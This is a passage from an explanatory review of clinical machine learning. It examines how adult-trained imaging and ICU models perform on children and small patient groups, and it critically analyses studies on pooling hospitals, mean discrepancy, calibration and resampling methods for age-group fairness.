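Every model did worse on children than on adults. With full fine-tuning, the average drop in score was 0.23 for the two older networks and 0.15 for the six foundation models. The smallest drop for any model was 0.10. The best score on children was 0.80, which RAD-DINO reached in the intermediate version.

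Training on medical images did not guarantee a smaller drop in performance. BioViL-T learned from chest X-rays and their written reports, yet with linear probing it scored 0.39 on children, worse than guessing. RAD-DINO has the same design and size as DINOv2 but scored 0.22 higher on children with linear probing. This suggests that learning from X-rays helps, but the two models also differed in training method and amount of data, and Inácio and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause.

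Adapting the models further to adult data did not generally make them worse on children. The average score on children rose from 0.61 with linear probing to 0.69 with full fine-tuning, although MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP did slightly better on children when their inner layers stayed frozen. A developer could not have chosen well from the adult scores alone, since in linear probing DINOv2 scored 0.06 higher than DenseNet-121 on adults but only 0.01 higher on children.

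The losses do not measure the effect of age alone. Inácio and colleagues point out that the adults and children came from different datasets, so the effect of age can't be separated from that of differences in imaging. The labelling also differed. In the adult training images, a finding counted as present if any one of three radiologists reported it, while a single radiologist labelled each child's image. "Other diseases" probably covers different illnesses in adults and children. Some findings were so rare in children that their AUROCs are unreliable, and each AUROC makes up a fifth of the average.

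The children in this collection were also mostly under two, as Cheng, Starosolski and Subramanian (2024) note in *Self-Supervised Learning for Building Robust Pediatric Chest X-ray Classification Models*. The benchmark therefore mainly tested adult models on the age group where they do worst, and their scores might be better for schoolchildren.

### Fine-tuning on children's images

Inácio and colleagues fine-tuned only on adults. Several other teams have fine-tuned adult models on children, mostly for segmentation, which means drawing the outline of an organ. The usual measure is the Dice score, which compares the area *A* that the model marked with the area *B* that an expert marked:

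$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

A score of 1 means the outlines match exactly and 0 means they don't overlap.

Laborie and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Kumar and colleagues compared three ways of training a model to outline organs on CT scans. The model trained only on adults scored at least 0.80 for every organ in adults, but between 0.07 and 0.65 in children aged two or under. The model trained only on children scored 0.78 to 0.97 across all organs and age groups. The model trained on both scored 0.79 to 0.97 and matched the adult-only model on adults.

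This is the clearest case here of pooling that worked for both children and adults. The task probably helped, because what counts as liver is the same at any age. A model trained on enough examples can therefore learn to identify children's livers without getting worse on adults'. Heart size is harder because a pooled model has to determine the patient's age before it can interpret the ratio.

Fine-tuning an adult model on children alone can make it perform worse on adults. Bermudez and colleagues fine-tuned an adult model that outlines brain regions on MRI scans. When they used only children's scans, its score rose from 0.82 to 0.90 on children but fell from 0.715 to 0.698 on adults. When they added adult scans to the fine-tuning data, the score rose to 0.89 on children and fell only to 0.704 on adults.

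Chatterjee and colleagues found that starting from an adult model made little difference if enough children's scans were available. TotalSegmentator, a widely used adult tool for outlining organs on CT, scored 0.81 on adults and 0.73 on children. Fine-tuning it on children's scans improved the score for every organ, but so did training a new model on children's scans from scratch, and the two models' scores did not differ significantly.

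Candemir and colleagues took a program built to outline adults' lungs on X-rays and adjusted it to match the lung shapes of children at different stages of growth. The adjustment helped the youngest children most.

| Age | Adult program | Adjusted program |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 0.368 | 0.860 |
| 2–11 | 0.832 | 0.925 |
| 11–18 | 0.938 | 0.945 |

A single score for children of every age would have hidden nearly all of this pattern, because the adult program would have looked adequate on a test set of mostly teenagers.

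The largest project trained its model across hospitals without moving the images. *KI in der Kindermedizin* (2026), an October press release from the German science news service idw, described a model that locates the tip of a breathing tube on newborns' X-rays. The researchers started with a model trained on adults, then trained it further at one hospital after another, using almost 3,000 X-rays from 30 neonatal intensive care units in 20 countries. Adult-trained models misjudged the tip's position by 4.30 cm on average, about the length of a newborn's windpipe. The fully trained model was off by 0.67 cm.

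This resembles the "retrained" models in the German fall study, which hardly improved on each hospital's own model. The newborn project had much more to gain, since its starting model was trained only on adults and each unit contributed only about 100 images on average. The error is averaged across 30 units, so the model could still do badly in a few of them, and even 0.67 cm matters in a newborn.

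### Learning from unlabelled images

Fine-tuning normally needs a specialist to label every image, and specialists in children's radiology are scarce. Self-supervised pretraining gets around part of this by giving the model a task that needs no labels. Cheng and colleagues used contrastive learning, in which a program makes two altered versions of each X-ray and the model learns to represent those two similarly and other X-rays differently. For versions *i* and *j* of the same image, the loss is

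$$\ell_{i,j}=-\ln\frac{e^{\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of numbers the model uses to represent version *i*, sim measures how similar two such lists are, and τ controls how strongly the closest wrong matches count. The loss is small when the two versions of one image are more similar to each other than to the rest of the batch.

They began with a model trained on 731,075 X-rays from 13 adult collections. They ran the contrastive step on children's X-rays from one private collection of 5,641 images, then trained the model on the same images with labels. They also removed printed text from the images and used a small network to bring out detail in the lungs. They tested the model on two collections of children's X-rays that were not used in training, the Vietnamese one and the Guangzhou one that Maleki and colleagues used.

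| AUROC on unseen children | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-supervised method |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Guangzhou | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The self-supervised model also matched the best result of ordinary fine-tuning on the two new collections, using less than 10% of their labelled images.

The 0.52 may matter more to anyone who pools sites, because that model had been fine-tuned on children and still did no better than guessing on children from another hospital. Cheng and colleagues also found that, in the model's internal representation, their own pediatric X-rays were further from the Vietnamese children's than from a collection of adults' X-rays. Age may partly explain this, since one pediatric collection covers ages 0 to 16 fairly evenly and the other is mostly infants. Adding some children to an adult pool may do little to improve predictions for children of another age or at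 another hospital.

### A commercial adult tool with a higher threshold

Hospitals usually can't retrain a product they buy, but they may be able to change its threshold. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which scores each finding on a chest X-ray from 0 to 100 and flags anything above 15. Lunit had trained it on 262,445 adult images. The team ran it on X-rays of 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a hospital in Freiburg, Germany, 200 of whom had at least one relevant finding. Lunit is among the authors' listed affiliations, but according to the paper, the company had no part in the study's design or analysis.

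The tool's AUROC was 0.94 overall, 0.91 at ages 2 to 6 and 0.96 at ages 7 to 14. At the adult threshold, it found a similar share of ill children in both groups, 88% and 86%. But among children without a relevant finding, it wrongly flagged 26% of the younger group and 10% of the older group. It was also weak on heart size, finding 53 of the 72 enlarged hearts and wrongly flagging 74 normal ones.

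The team then looked for the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in these children, which turned out to be 44.5.

| All 958 children | Threshold 15 | Threshold 44.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill children missed (of 200) | 25 | 40 |
| Other children flagged (of 758) | 134 | 58 |
| False negative rate | 12.5% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 43% | 27% |

The new threshold removes 76 false alarms but misses 15 more ill children. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens after a child is flagged, which the sum of sensitivity and specificity does not take into account. Agarwal and colleagues chose the threshold and measured its performance on the same children, so the figures probably overstate its performance somewhat.

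Other results suggest that a threshold of 44.5 would not suit every hospital. According to Laborie and colleagues, Shin and colleagues found that the best thresholds for adult software in patients up to 18 were 14 for consolidation, 11 for a collapsed lung and 6 for fluid around the lungs. All three are below the adult setting of 15, while the Freiburg value is about three times that setting. The Freiburg threshold covers all findings, including heart size, which may account for some of the difference. Shin and colleagues' lower threshold also helped little in children aged two or under, raising the share of collapsed lungs that the software found only from 50% to 60%.

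Agarwal and colleagues left out children under two because their anatomy and illnesses differ so much from those of older patients. In an earlier study of the same product, Shin and colleagues found an accuracy of 87.5% across all ages up to 18, and 96.9% when they excluded heart size and the youngest children. Children aged two or under accounted for 81.5% of the wrong results.

### A heart-tracing model trained mostly on children

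If adult models fail on children because their training data covers too narrow a range of bodies, a model trained mostly on children might work better on adults than adult models do on children. *An ECG foundation model for generalizable cardiac function prediction across the lifespan* (2026) offers some evidence from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers trained the model, ECG-Fyler, on 782,138 ECGs from 255,271 patients at Boston Children's Hospital. The median age was 10.9 years, and the middle half of the patients were between 2.8 and 16.8. The training labels were Fyler codes, which record heart conditions in detail.

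The main test was to detect a weak left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body. Doctors measure its strength by the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that it pumps out with each beat. At the Boston hospital, ECG-Fyler reached an AUROC of 0.80 for detecting an ejection fraction of 40% or less with only 100 labelled examples, while other ECG foundation models stayed below 0.65. With more examples, ECG-Fyler reached 0.94.

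The researchers then tested it on adults at Columbia University's hospital in New York, whose median age was 64. It scored 0.83 for the same 40% cutoff. After they fine-tuned it on less than 10% of the Columbia data, it scored 0.87 for a 45% cutoff, compared with 0.85 for an earlier model that Columbia had trained fully on its own patients. Because the cutoffs differ, the change from 0.83 to 0.87 does not measure the gain from fine-tuning. The lead over Columbia's model is small, and the confidence intervals (0.86 to 0.88 and 0.84 to 0.87) overlap.

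Even so, ECG-Fyler, which was trained mostly on children, matched a local adult model using a small part of the local data. No adult-trained X-ray model in Inácio and colleagues' benchmark came close to doing the same for children. But the experiments differed in that ECG-Fyler had adult ECGs from Columbia to adapt to, while Inácio and colleagues gave their models no children's images. The Boston patients also included some adults, and many had hearts of unusual shape and function, so ECG-Fyler learned from a wide range of hearts. There was no equally large adult collection with the same detailed labels, so the benefit might come from the labels or the number of recordings rather than the patients' ages.

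The amount of local data was small only by the standards of adult medicine. The Columbia collection has 82,543 ECGs paired with heart scans, so just under 10% of it could be about 8,000 pairs. That is more than the 6,026 children Zamora Hua and colleagues counted in all 135 public imaging datasets with usable ages.

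## Adding hospitals to a training set

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding a second hospital's chest X-rays to a training set often made a network less accurate for the group of patients on which it performed worst. Developers often expect another hospital's data to help, since one hospital may have many of the patients that another lacks. Adding children's scans to an adult training set did help one model outline children's organs, without making it worse on adults.

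They used the four public collections that Rafferty and Rajan later compared, and nine yes-or-no labels such as pneumonia. For each label and each ordered pair of hospitals, they trained one network on the first hospital's images and another on images from both, for 12 × 9 = 108 comparisons. They tested both networks on new images from both hospitals, which favored the two-hospital network because only it had trained on images from both.

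The team divided the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease, and scored each network by its lowest accuracy across the four. The team did not use age or race to define the groups. The two-hospital network had the lower worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). When the team cut the combined training set to the size of the single hospital's, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit of a second hospital came from having more images.

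### How the hospital becomes a cue

Disease rates vary widely between the four collections.

| Share of images with the label | Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | Stanford (CheXpert) | NIH | Spain (PadChest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Collapsed lung | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

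As in Zech and colleagues' experiments, such differences let a network use the hospital as a cue for the disease. In a pool of Boston and NIH images, guessing pneumonia from the hospital alone is right for sick Boston patients and healthy NIH patients (Compton and colleagues' "shortcut group") and wrong for healthy Boston patients and sick NIH patients (the "leftover group"). If a network relies on the hospital, its accuracy should rise in the shortcut group and fall in the leftover group. This happened in 37 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital did harm, and in 44 of the 47 the worst-performing group was one of the leftover ones.

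Even networks trained only to detect disease developed internal representations that separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from their training data. A network trained to recognise the source could tell Boston and Stanford images from NIH and Spanish ones with 99.6% accuracy using the central 8-by-8-pixel patch of each image.

Some of the harm may come from lower risk estimates more than from worse detection. A network that has learned both hospitals' pneumonia rates would give a Boston patient about 5.5 times the odds of pneumonia it gives an NIH patient with the same shadow on the lung. If the rates are real, these predictions are well calibrated at both hospitals. But more of the sick NIH patients then fall below a shared cut-off and count as errors, whereas a network trained on Boston alone would overestimate their risk and catch more of them. The median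 worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%, which suggests that the networks missed most of the sick patients at one hospital or the other, whatever data they trained on. A separate threshold for each hospital might have recovered some of the loss. Compton and colleagues still regard the link between hospital and disease as spurious, because it does not help identify the sick patients within either hospital.

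The pattern across comparisons fits both explanations. For most diseases, the lower the disease rate at the added hospital relative to the original, the more the addition hurt. Adding the NIH collection, which had the lowest rates for several diseases, did harm in 59% of comparisons, compared with 33% for Boston.

### When balancing helped

The usual remedy is to make the disease equally common at both hospitals. Compton and colleagues did this by dropping images of patients without the disease from the hospital with the lower rate until the rates matched. Matching pneumonia rates between Boston and the NIH this way means discarding about 91,000 of the NIH's 113,000 images.

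In the 47 comparisons where adding a second hospital had made results worse, balancing the pair improved on the unbalanced pair in 45 but beat training on one hospital in only 33. In the 61 comparisons where the second hospital had already helped, balancing made the result worse in 26, probably because it discarded so many images. Two balanced hospitals were worse than one in 21 of all 108 comparisons, down from 47 without balancing. Balancing helped most where the two hospitals' disease rates differed most.

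Balancing also has a drawback that worst-group accuracy does not measure. A network trained on the balanced pair would learn a pneumonia rate of 6.8% for both hospitals and overestimate the average risk at the NIH about fivefold. It would need recalibration there before a clinic could use its probabilities. Compton and colleagues tested only this way of balancing, and only on X-rays.

Training on one hospital's data is also risky if the model will be used elsewhere. Rafferty and Rajan tested each of their single-collection networks on the other three collections. One network trained on the Spanish images had an average AUROC of 0.94 on new Spanish images, 0.81 on the NIH's, 0.65 on Stanford's and 0.58 on Boston's. Thresholds transferred even less well. With thresholds chosen at the training hospital, most networks flagged nearly all patients elsewhere, sick or not.

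*Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* supports pooling. With the amount of training data held fixed, models trained on several cohorts did significantly better in new settings than models trained on one. This result concerns hospitals outside the training set, so it is compatible with Compton and colleagues' finding about the worst group inside it. A developer has to decide whether performance at new hospitals or performance for the worst group matters more for the intended use.

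### Choosing a hospital by similarity

If some additions help and others hurt, it would be useful to know which before training. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe the choice as a trade-off. More records reduce the errors that come from a small sample, but records from elsewhere pull the training set away from the patients the model is for. In a simplified version, a training set of *n* records has $n_1$ from the local hospital, at a distance $\delta_1$ from the local test patients, and the rest from another hospital, at a distance $\delta_2$:

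$$\delta=\frac{n_1}{n}\,\delta_1+\Big(1-\frac{n_1}{n}\Big)\,\delta_2$$

If the other hospital's patients are further from the target population than the local records are, each record added from there increases the training set's distance from that population. Real distance measures are not simple averages over records, but Shen and colleagues prove that adding a sufficiently distant source increases a wide class of them.

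One study tested the effect of adding hospitals using eICU, a public database of intensive care stays at 208 American hospitals. Models were trained to predict death on 1,500 stays from each of the 12 largest hospitals and tested on 400 others. Adding hospital 443's records raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. At hospital 73, training on hospital 199's records instead of its own raised the AUROC by 0.06. Hospital 73's death rate was 1.9%, compared with 5 to 10% at the others, so its own 1,500 records included only about 28 deaths.

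To measure distance, Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. The score is the probability it assigns to the added hospital's records coming from that hospital. A score near 50% means the hospitals are alike, and one near 100% means they differ a lot. Scores from 50 records were almost the same as scores from 2,000. Across pairs of hospitals, the score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUROC from training at one hospital and testing at the other, a real but weak relationship that accounts for about 9% of the variation. Differences in the hospitals' age, sex and race make-up did not predict the change.

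For hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals raised the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Hospital 443 also gained more from similar hospitals. Adding a random mixture of all the other hospitals left hospital 199's AUROC at 0.842.

The lowest accuracy among racial groups followed no such pattern. When Shen and colleagues added the three most similar hospitals, it rose from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443 but fell from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199. They attribute the fall to small samples, and the patient counts support this. Hospital 199 had 42 Black patients and 48 patients of "other" race among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would include seven or eight of each, and two more wrong predictions would be enough to lower a group's accuracy by 25 points.

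*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* studies another pair of intensive care sources, a European university hospital and the Boston database MIMIC-IV, and concludes more cautiously that outside data or models are useful only when local data are scarce or unavailable. Simpler models also transferred between the two hospitals more reliably than complex ones.

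### Adding records to help one group

Two of the same researchers returned to the question in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), focusing mainly on the worst-off groups. The study used the same 12 intensive care hospitals and grouped patients by recorded race as Black, White or Other. Most hospitals had too few Asian patients to report separately. The experiment did not compare age groups.

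For each hospital, they trained a baseline model on 1,000 local records and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 records from one other hospital and measured the change in accuracy for each group. As a control, they added 1,000 more local records instead. In another experiment, they added only records from the group they wanted to help, up to 1,000. They repeated the experiments with logistic regression, LightGBM (a method that combines decision trees) and LSTM (a neural network for measurements taken over time).

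A gain overall often went with a loss for a small group.

| Target hospital | Overall result of adding a hospital | Groups that lost | Approximate number in the 400 test patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 458 | Accuracy rose with every source | Other, with nearly every source | 21 |
| 420 | Accuracy rose | Black and Other, with some sources | 18 and 32 |
| 167 | AUROC rose with every source | Black, with every source | 29 |

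The last column, calculated from the hospitals' patient counts, is a reason for caution. With 21 patients, one changed prediction moves accuracy by almost five points. At a death rate of 5 to 10%, the 29 Black patients at hospital 167 would include two or three deaths, far too few for a reliable AUROC. The losses with nearly every source are also less striking than they look, because all comparisons at a hospital share one baseline. If the baseline model happened to do well on those patients, every added source would seem to make predictions worse for them.

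Adding more local records usually improved accuracy, both overall and by group, but another available addition was typically better. At hospital 420, adding local records sometimes reduced accuracy for the smaller groups too.

### Three selection rules that failed

Tan and colleagues then checked whether a developer could have picked a good source hospital in advance, using one of three rules. The most obvious is to choose the hospital where the group makes up the largest share of patients. A developer trying to improve predictions for Black patients would then choose hospital 443, where 53% of patients were Black, over hospital 338, where about 1% were. The second is to choose the hospital with the most records from the group. The third is to choose the hospital whose patients in the group are most similar to the local ones, based on Shen and colleagues' similarity score calculated within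 the group alone.

None of the rules reliably predicted which added hospitals would raise accuracy for a patient group, with one exception. For the LSTM, all three rules were significantly related to the change in accuracy for Black patients, but not for the other groups. Logistic regression and LightGBM showed no similar relationship.

These results seem to conflict with Rolf and colleagues' formula, in which a group's error falls as its own records accumulate, but the formula assumes the new records come from the same population as the old ones. Black patients at another hospital may have different illnesses, treatments and death rates, and the hospital may record them differently. Tan and colleagues also noticed that the target hospital mattered more than the source. Models for hospitals 443 and 252 improved with data from almost any other hospital, while those for hospitals 199 and 73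 improved little or got worse.

They repeated the test on MIMIC-IV, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as three separate sources and predicting death in hospital. The table shows the changes in accuracy for urgent patients, in percentage points.

| Records added | All | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elective | +0.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
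| Emergency | +0.5 | −4.2 | −1.8 | +0.7 | +1.6 | −0.1 |
| More urgent | +0.2 | −1.2 | +1.8 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Urgent patients in the dataset | 746 | 12 | 17 | 16 | 318 | 383 |

The column headings here differ from those in Tan and colleagues' table of these changes, which are shifted by one column. The changes for the five groups average to the change for all patients only if the column headed "Asian" in their table holds the overall figure, and their later tables agree with this reading. Their text follows the shifted headings, so two losses it reports for Black and Hispanic patients are those for Asian and Black patients, respectively.

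With the headings corrected, the largest loss was in a group with 12 patients in the whole dataset. The selection rules again did not correlate significantly with the results, but there were only nine combinations of target and source. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the test could have missed a moderately useful rule.

*Beyond Pooling* (2026) suggests choosing individual records instead of whole hospitals. It compares plain pooling, random subsampling and matching, which selects records so that the combined set resembles the target population. Its mathematical guarantees favour matching, because the other two methods leave the differences between sites in the data. But matching can only use what the records contain. Matching on age alone, for instance, would leave the gap in fall rates between the two German hospitals almost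 unchanged.

### Mean discrepancy

Having found that the make-up of a source was a poor guide, Tan and colleagues looked at outcome rates instead. They define the mean discrepancy of a model *f* on a set of patients *D* as the difference between the share of patients it flags and the share who have the outcome:

$$\text{Disc}(f,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\left|\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\big(\hat y-y\big)\right|$$

Here $\hat y$ is 1 if the model flags the patient and 0 if it doesn't, and $y$ is 1 or 0 for the outcome. The difference $\hat y-y$ is therefore +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for a correct prediction. Adding these up over all patients gives FP − FN, so

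$$\text{Disc}=\frac{|FP-FN|}{|D|}\;\le\;\frac{FP+FN}{|D|}=1-\text{accuracy}$$

The inequality holds because false positives and false negatives can cancel on the left but not on the right. Rearranged, it puts a ceiling on accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}\le 1-\text{Disc}$$

In the invented nursing home and child care example, the fever-only model flagged 400 of the 1,000 children at a threshold of 20%, and 22 children went to hospital. The discrepancy was 37.8%, so accuracy among the children could not exceed 62.2%, and it was 61%. A low discrepancy does not guarantee high accuracy. Among the 9,000 residents, the model flagged 1,800 people and 1,800 went to hospital, so the discrepancy was zero and accuracy could have been as high as 100%. It was only 80%, because the model missed 900 people who went to hospital and flagged 900 who did not.

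In the hospital data, groups with a larger discrepancy had lower accuracy, as the inequality implies. When an added source changed a group's discrepancy, the group's accuracy tended to change in the opposite direction, although this relationship was weaker for White patients. The relationship is partly arithmetic, because few patients die in intensive care and almost all the errors of a model that flags hardly anyone are missed deaths. The model's discrepancy then nearly equals its error rate, so the two rise and fall together.

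This may be why adding other hospitals' records improved accuracy so little at hospital 73. Its death rate of 1.9% was much lower than the others', so adding almost any hospital would make a model overpredict deaths there. The model could still get better at ranking patients, as the gain in AUROC from hospital 199's records suggests.

The rule that Tan and colleagues draw from this is to add the source that most reduces the discrepancy for the target group *a*:

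$$i^*=\arg\min_i\;\text{Disc}\big(f_{train+i},D^a_{test}\big)-\text{Disc}\big(f_{train},D^a_{test}\big)$$

The second part is the same for every source, so the rule amounts to training a model with each candidate and keeping the one with the smallest discrepancy. As written, it needs local test patients from the group, with known outcomes. A developer who has those patients can measure each candidate model's accuracy directly, so the discrepancy is more useful for explaining past results than for predicting future ones. Choosing a source on the test patients also inflates the chosen model's score on them, so the developer would need a further set of patients for a fair check.

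The discrepancy depends only on how many local patients the model flags and on the group's outcome rate. A hospital that knew this rate from its annual statistics could therefore apply the rule to patients whose individual outcomes it had not yet recorded.

A low discrepancy is not always desirable in a clinic, because it means flagging about as many people as will have the outcome, and many clinics want to flag more. At its usual threshold, the ovarian cancer model ADNEX had eight times as many false alarms as missed cancers, which gives a discrepancy of 16%. A higher threshold would reduce the discrepancy but miss more cancers. Comparing average predicted risk with the observed rate would avoid this problem because it does not depend on the threshold.

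### Calibration after adding a hospital

Recalibrating a model after training is the standard way to correct its risk levels. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each predicted risk with one closer to the observed rate without reversing the order of any two patients. They fitted the correction to 200 held-out records from the same mixture of hospitals as the training set.

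The paper concludes that choosing a good source and then calibrating works best, giving the highest best-case results on average and better worst-case results. Its figures support only part of this. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the best, median and worst source for each group.

| | Black: uncalibrated | Black: calibrated | Other: uncalibrated | Other: calibrated | White: uncalibrated | White: calibrated |
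|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best source | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median source | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst source | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

The best case improved for White patients and the Other group but not for Black patients. The worst case improved only for White patients. For Black patients it fell from −4.1 to −5.9, a difference well within the margins of error that Tan and colleagues give. For the Other group it fell from −3.4 to −13.0, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

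A likely reason is that the same correction curve is applied to all patients. White patients were the majority at 11 of the 12 hospitals and would have had the most influence on the curve. If the model overestimated risk for White patients and underestimated it for the Other group, a curve that lowered all predicted risks would make predictions more accurate for White patients and less accurate for the Other group. The calibration sets were also far too small for a precise curve. At death rates of 5 to 10%, 200 records include 10 to 20 deaths, perhaps one of them in the Other group.

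Tan and colleagues also found that the best source without calibration nearly always did better than the worst source with it. They take this as evidence that the choice of data matters more than calibration. But they picked the best source after seeing the results. With 11 other hospitals and a few dozen test patients in a group, some source would come out several points ahead by luck even if all were equally good. The uncalibrated results for Black patients, +4.2 at best, +0.6 in the middle and −4.1 at worst, are roughly what luck alone would produce.

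### From racial groups to age groups

Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) did report results by age in *CheXclusion*, a study of pooled hospitals. They trained separate networks on three of the X-ray collections that Compton and colleagues later used, and another on all three combined (707,626 images). For each disease, they measured the share of sick patients that the network detected in each of five age bands, then calculated the gap between the best and worst bands.

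| Training and test images | Average gap between age bands | Images from ages 0–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.245 | 2.2% |
| Stanford | 0.270 | 0.9% |
| NIH | 0.413 | 6.1% |
| All three | 0.215 | 2.4% |

The combined network had the smallest gap, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that multi-site data may reduce bias. It still had a lower detection rate in patients under 20 than in the median age band for five of seven diseases. The comparison is weaker than Compton and colleagues' because each network was tested on images from its own collection and the combined one covered fewer diseases. The NIH average includes a gap of 1.00 for emphysema, meaning that the network found every case in one age band and none in another. This can happen when a band has only a few cases, and the NIH test set had roughly 110 images from people over 80. Finding out whether pooling narrowed the gap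 would require testing all four networks on the same patients.

Mean discrepancy applies to age groups too, and it probably matters more for them. Hispanic and Black patients had almost the same death rate in Chen and colleagues' intensive care notes, but at the German university hospital, people in their nineties fell three times as often as people in their sixties. The larger the difference in outcome rates, the further a model's predictions can be from one group's rate while fitting the other's.

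Unlike race, age is accepted by doctors as a predictor of most illnesses. A model with age as an input can learn a separate level of risk for each age, as the fever model did once it had the extra term. The remaining danger is adding a hospital where people *of the same age* have a different outcome rate, as at the two German hospitals. Before adding a hospital, a developer could compare its outcome rate in each age band with the local rate, which requires only counts. This is an inference from Compton and colleagues' disease rates and Tan and colleagues' discrepancies, and neither team tested it by age.

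The rule about group size may hold up better for children than it did for Black patients. All 12 intensive care hospitals already had some Black patients, whereas a general hospital may have no children. The first few hundred children's records from elsewhere would then add information that the local data lack, and the improvements from fine-tuning adult imaging models on children suggest that the gain can be large. Compton and colleagues similarly argue that a hospital with very few sick patients can gain from a source with many, even if the network also learns to use the hospital as a cue.

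The intensive care hospitals were also much more alike than the sites in most age-skewed pools. All were American, treated critically ill patients and contributed data to the same database. Shen and colleagues found that differences in age make-up did not predict how well a model transferred, but the patients at these hospitals probably differed only modestly in age. The age difference between a geriatric ward and a child care centre is much larger. A classifier would tell their records apart almost every time, so the similarity score would be close to its maximum for every such pair and could not rank the sources.

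## Reweighting, resampling and separate models for small age groups

A developer who can't get more records of children or young adults can change how a model uses the existing ones. The options are to count some records more than others, to copy records or create artificial ones, or to fit a separate model for each age group. Counting each child record nine times did little for the fever-only model in the nursing home example, because fever alone doesn't distinguish a child from a resident. Real models have more inputs, and several teams have tested these methods on real patients, though often with groups defined by race, sex or income instead of age.

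### Duplicating the deaths of one age group

Most resampling methods correct class imbalance across the whole training set. Random oversampling duplicates patients with the outcome until they are as numerous as the others, and random undersampling discards patients without it. A popular variant called SMOTE creates artificial patients at random points between a patient with the outcome and similar patients who also had it. None of these methods adjusts for age, so in a hospital dataset most of the added records would describe older patients, who account for most of the deaths.

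Afrose and colleagues designed double prioritized (DP) bias correction to add only the scarcest records, such as deaths among patients under 30. It works as follows:

1. Choose a group *g*, and duplicate the training records of its patients with the outcome up to 19 times. With the original, this makes 20 training sets.
2. Train one model on each set.
3. Adjust each model's probabilities with isotonic regression on separate validation patients, none of them duplicated.
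4. Give each model a threshold. Of the three thresholds with the best F1 scores, take the one with the highest balanced accuracy, the average of the share of patients with the outcome and the share without it that the model classifies correctly.
5. Keep the three models with the highest balanced accuracy. From these, choose the one with the largest area under the precision-recall curve for group *g*, which measures how precise the model's flags are as it catches more and more of the cases.
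6. Use the chosen model only for new patients from group *g*.

Duplicating a record *k* times is the same as counting it *k* + 1 times, so each candidate model minimises

$$\sum_{i}\ell_i+k\sum_{i\in g,\;y_i=1}\ell_i\qquad k=0,1,\dots,19$$

The team tested DP on 14,681 intensive care stays to predict death in hospital, and on 199,000 breast cancer patients from an American cancer registry to predict death within five years. Patients under 30 made up 4% of the intensive care records and 0.6% of the cancer records. The team also predicted lung cancer survival and sudden deterioration in intensive care.

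Before any correction, the intensive care model flagged 61% of the patients who died. Its recall varied moderately with age, from 51% to 72%, but its precision was much lower in the young. Of the flagged patients under 30, 9% died, compared with 40% of all flagged patients. The model's 17 clinical measurements did not include age, so, like the fever-only model, it could not adjust for a lower death rate among the young, which would produce more false alarms.

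DP raised recall for the groups that the original model served worst. The share of deaths found rose from 58% to 75% for breast cancer patients aged 40 to 50, and from 51% to 66% for intensive care patients aged 90 or over. Across four poorly served groups in intensive care (Black patients, Asian patients, those under 30 and those aged 90 or over), the relative gains in recall ranged from 6% to 38%.

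The paper also reports a 200% gain in recall for intensive care patients under 30, but this compares DP with a version of the original model that had a separate threshold for each group. For recall to triple, that version must have found no more than a third of the young patients' deaths, whereas the original model with a shared threshold found at least half of the deaths in every age group. The separate threshold failed because the team chose it using very few young patients.

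Higher recall was also less urgent for patients under 30, whose main problem was false alarms. Afrose and colleagues note that DP lowered balanced accuracy for this group in one comparison because the model wrongly flagged more survivors.

### DP compared with ordinary resampling

The team compared DP with four oversampling and four undersampling methods. They divided the highest recall of any age group by the lowest, and counted a ratio below 1.25 as fair under the 80% rule. In intensive care, DP's ratio for age was only 5.6% lower than that of plain oversampling and 34.5% lower than that of the worst method. For breast cancer, the reductions ranged from 23.3% to 88.0%. The 88% in the paper's summary comes from comparing DP with the weakest competitor, an undersampling method called Distant.

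A model with a low ratio can still predict poorly. In the lung cancer task, where survival was the rarer outcome, the undersampling method NearMiss1 had the most equal recall across ages, between 63% and 100%, but its precision was as low as 3% in some age groups.

Ordinary reweighting, which gave each breast cancer death a weight of 3.94 and each survivor 0.57, barely changed the results for ages 40 to 50. Increasing the weights only for deaths in that age group raised recall from 58% to 76%, about the same as with DP.

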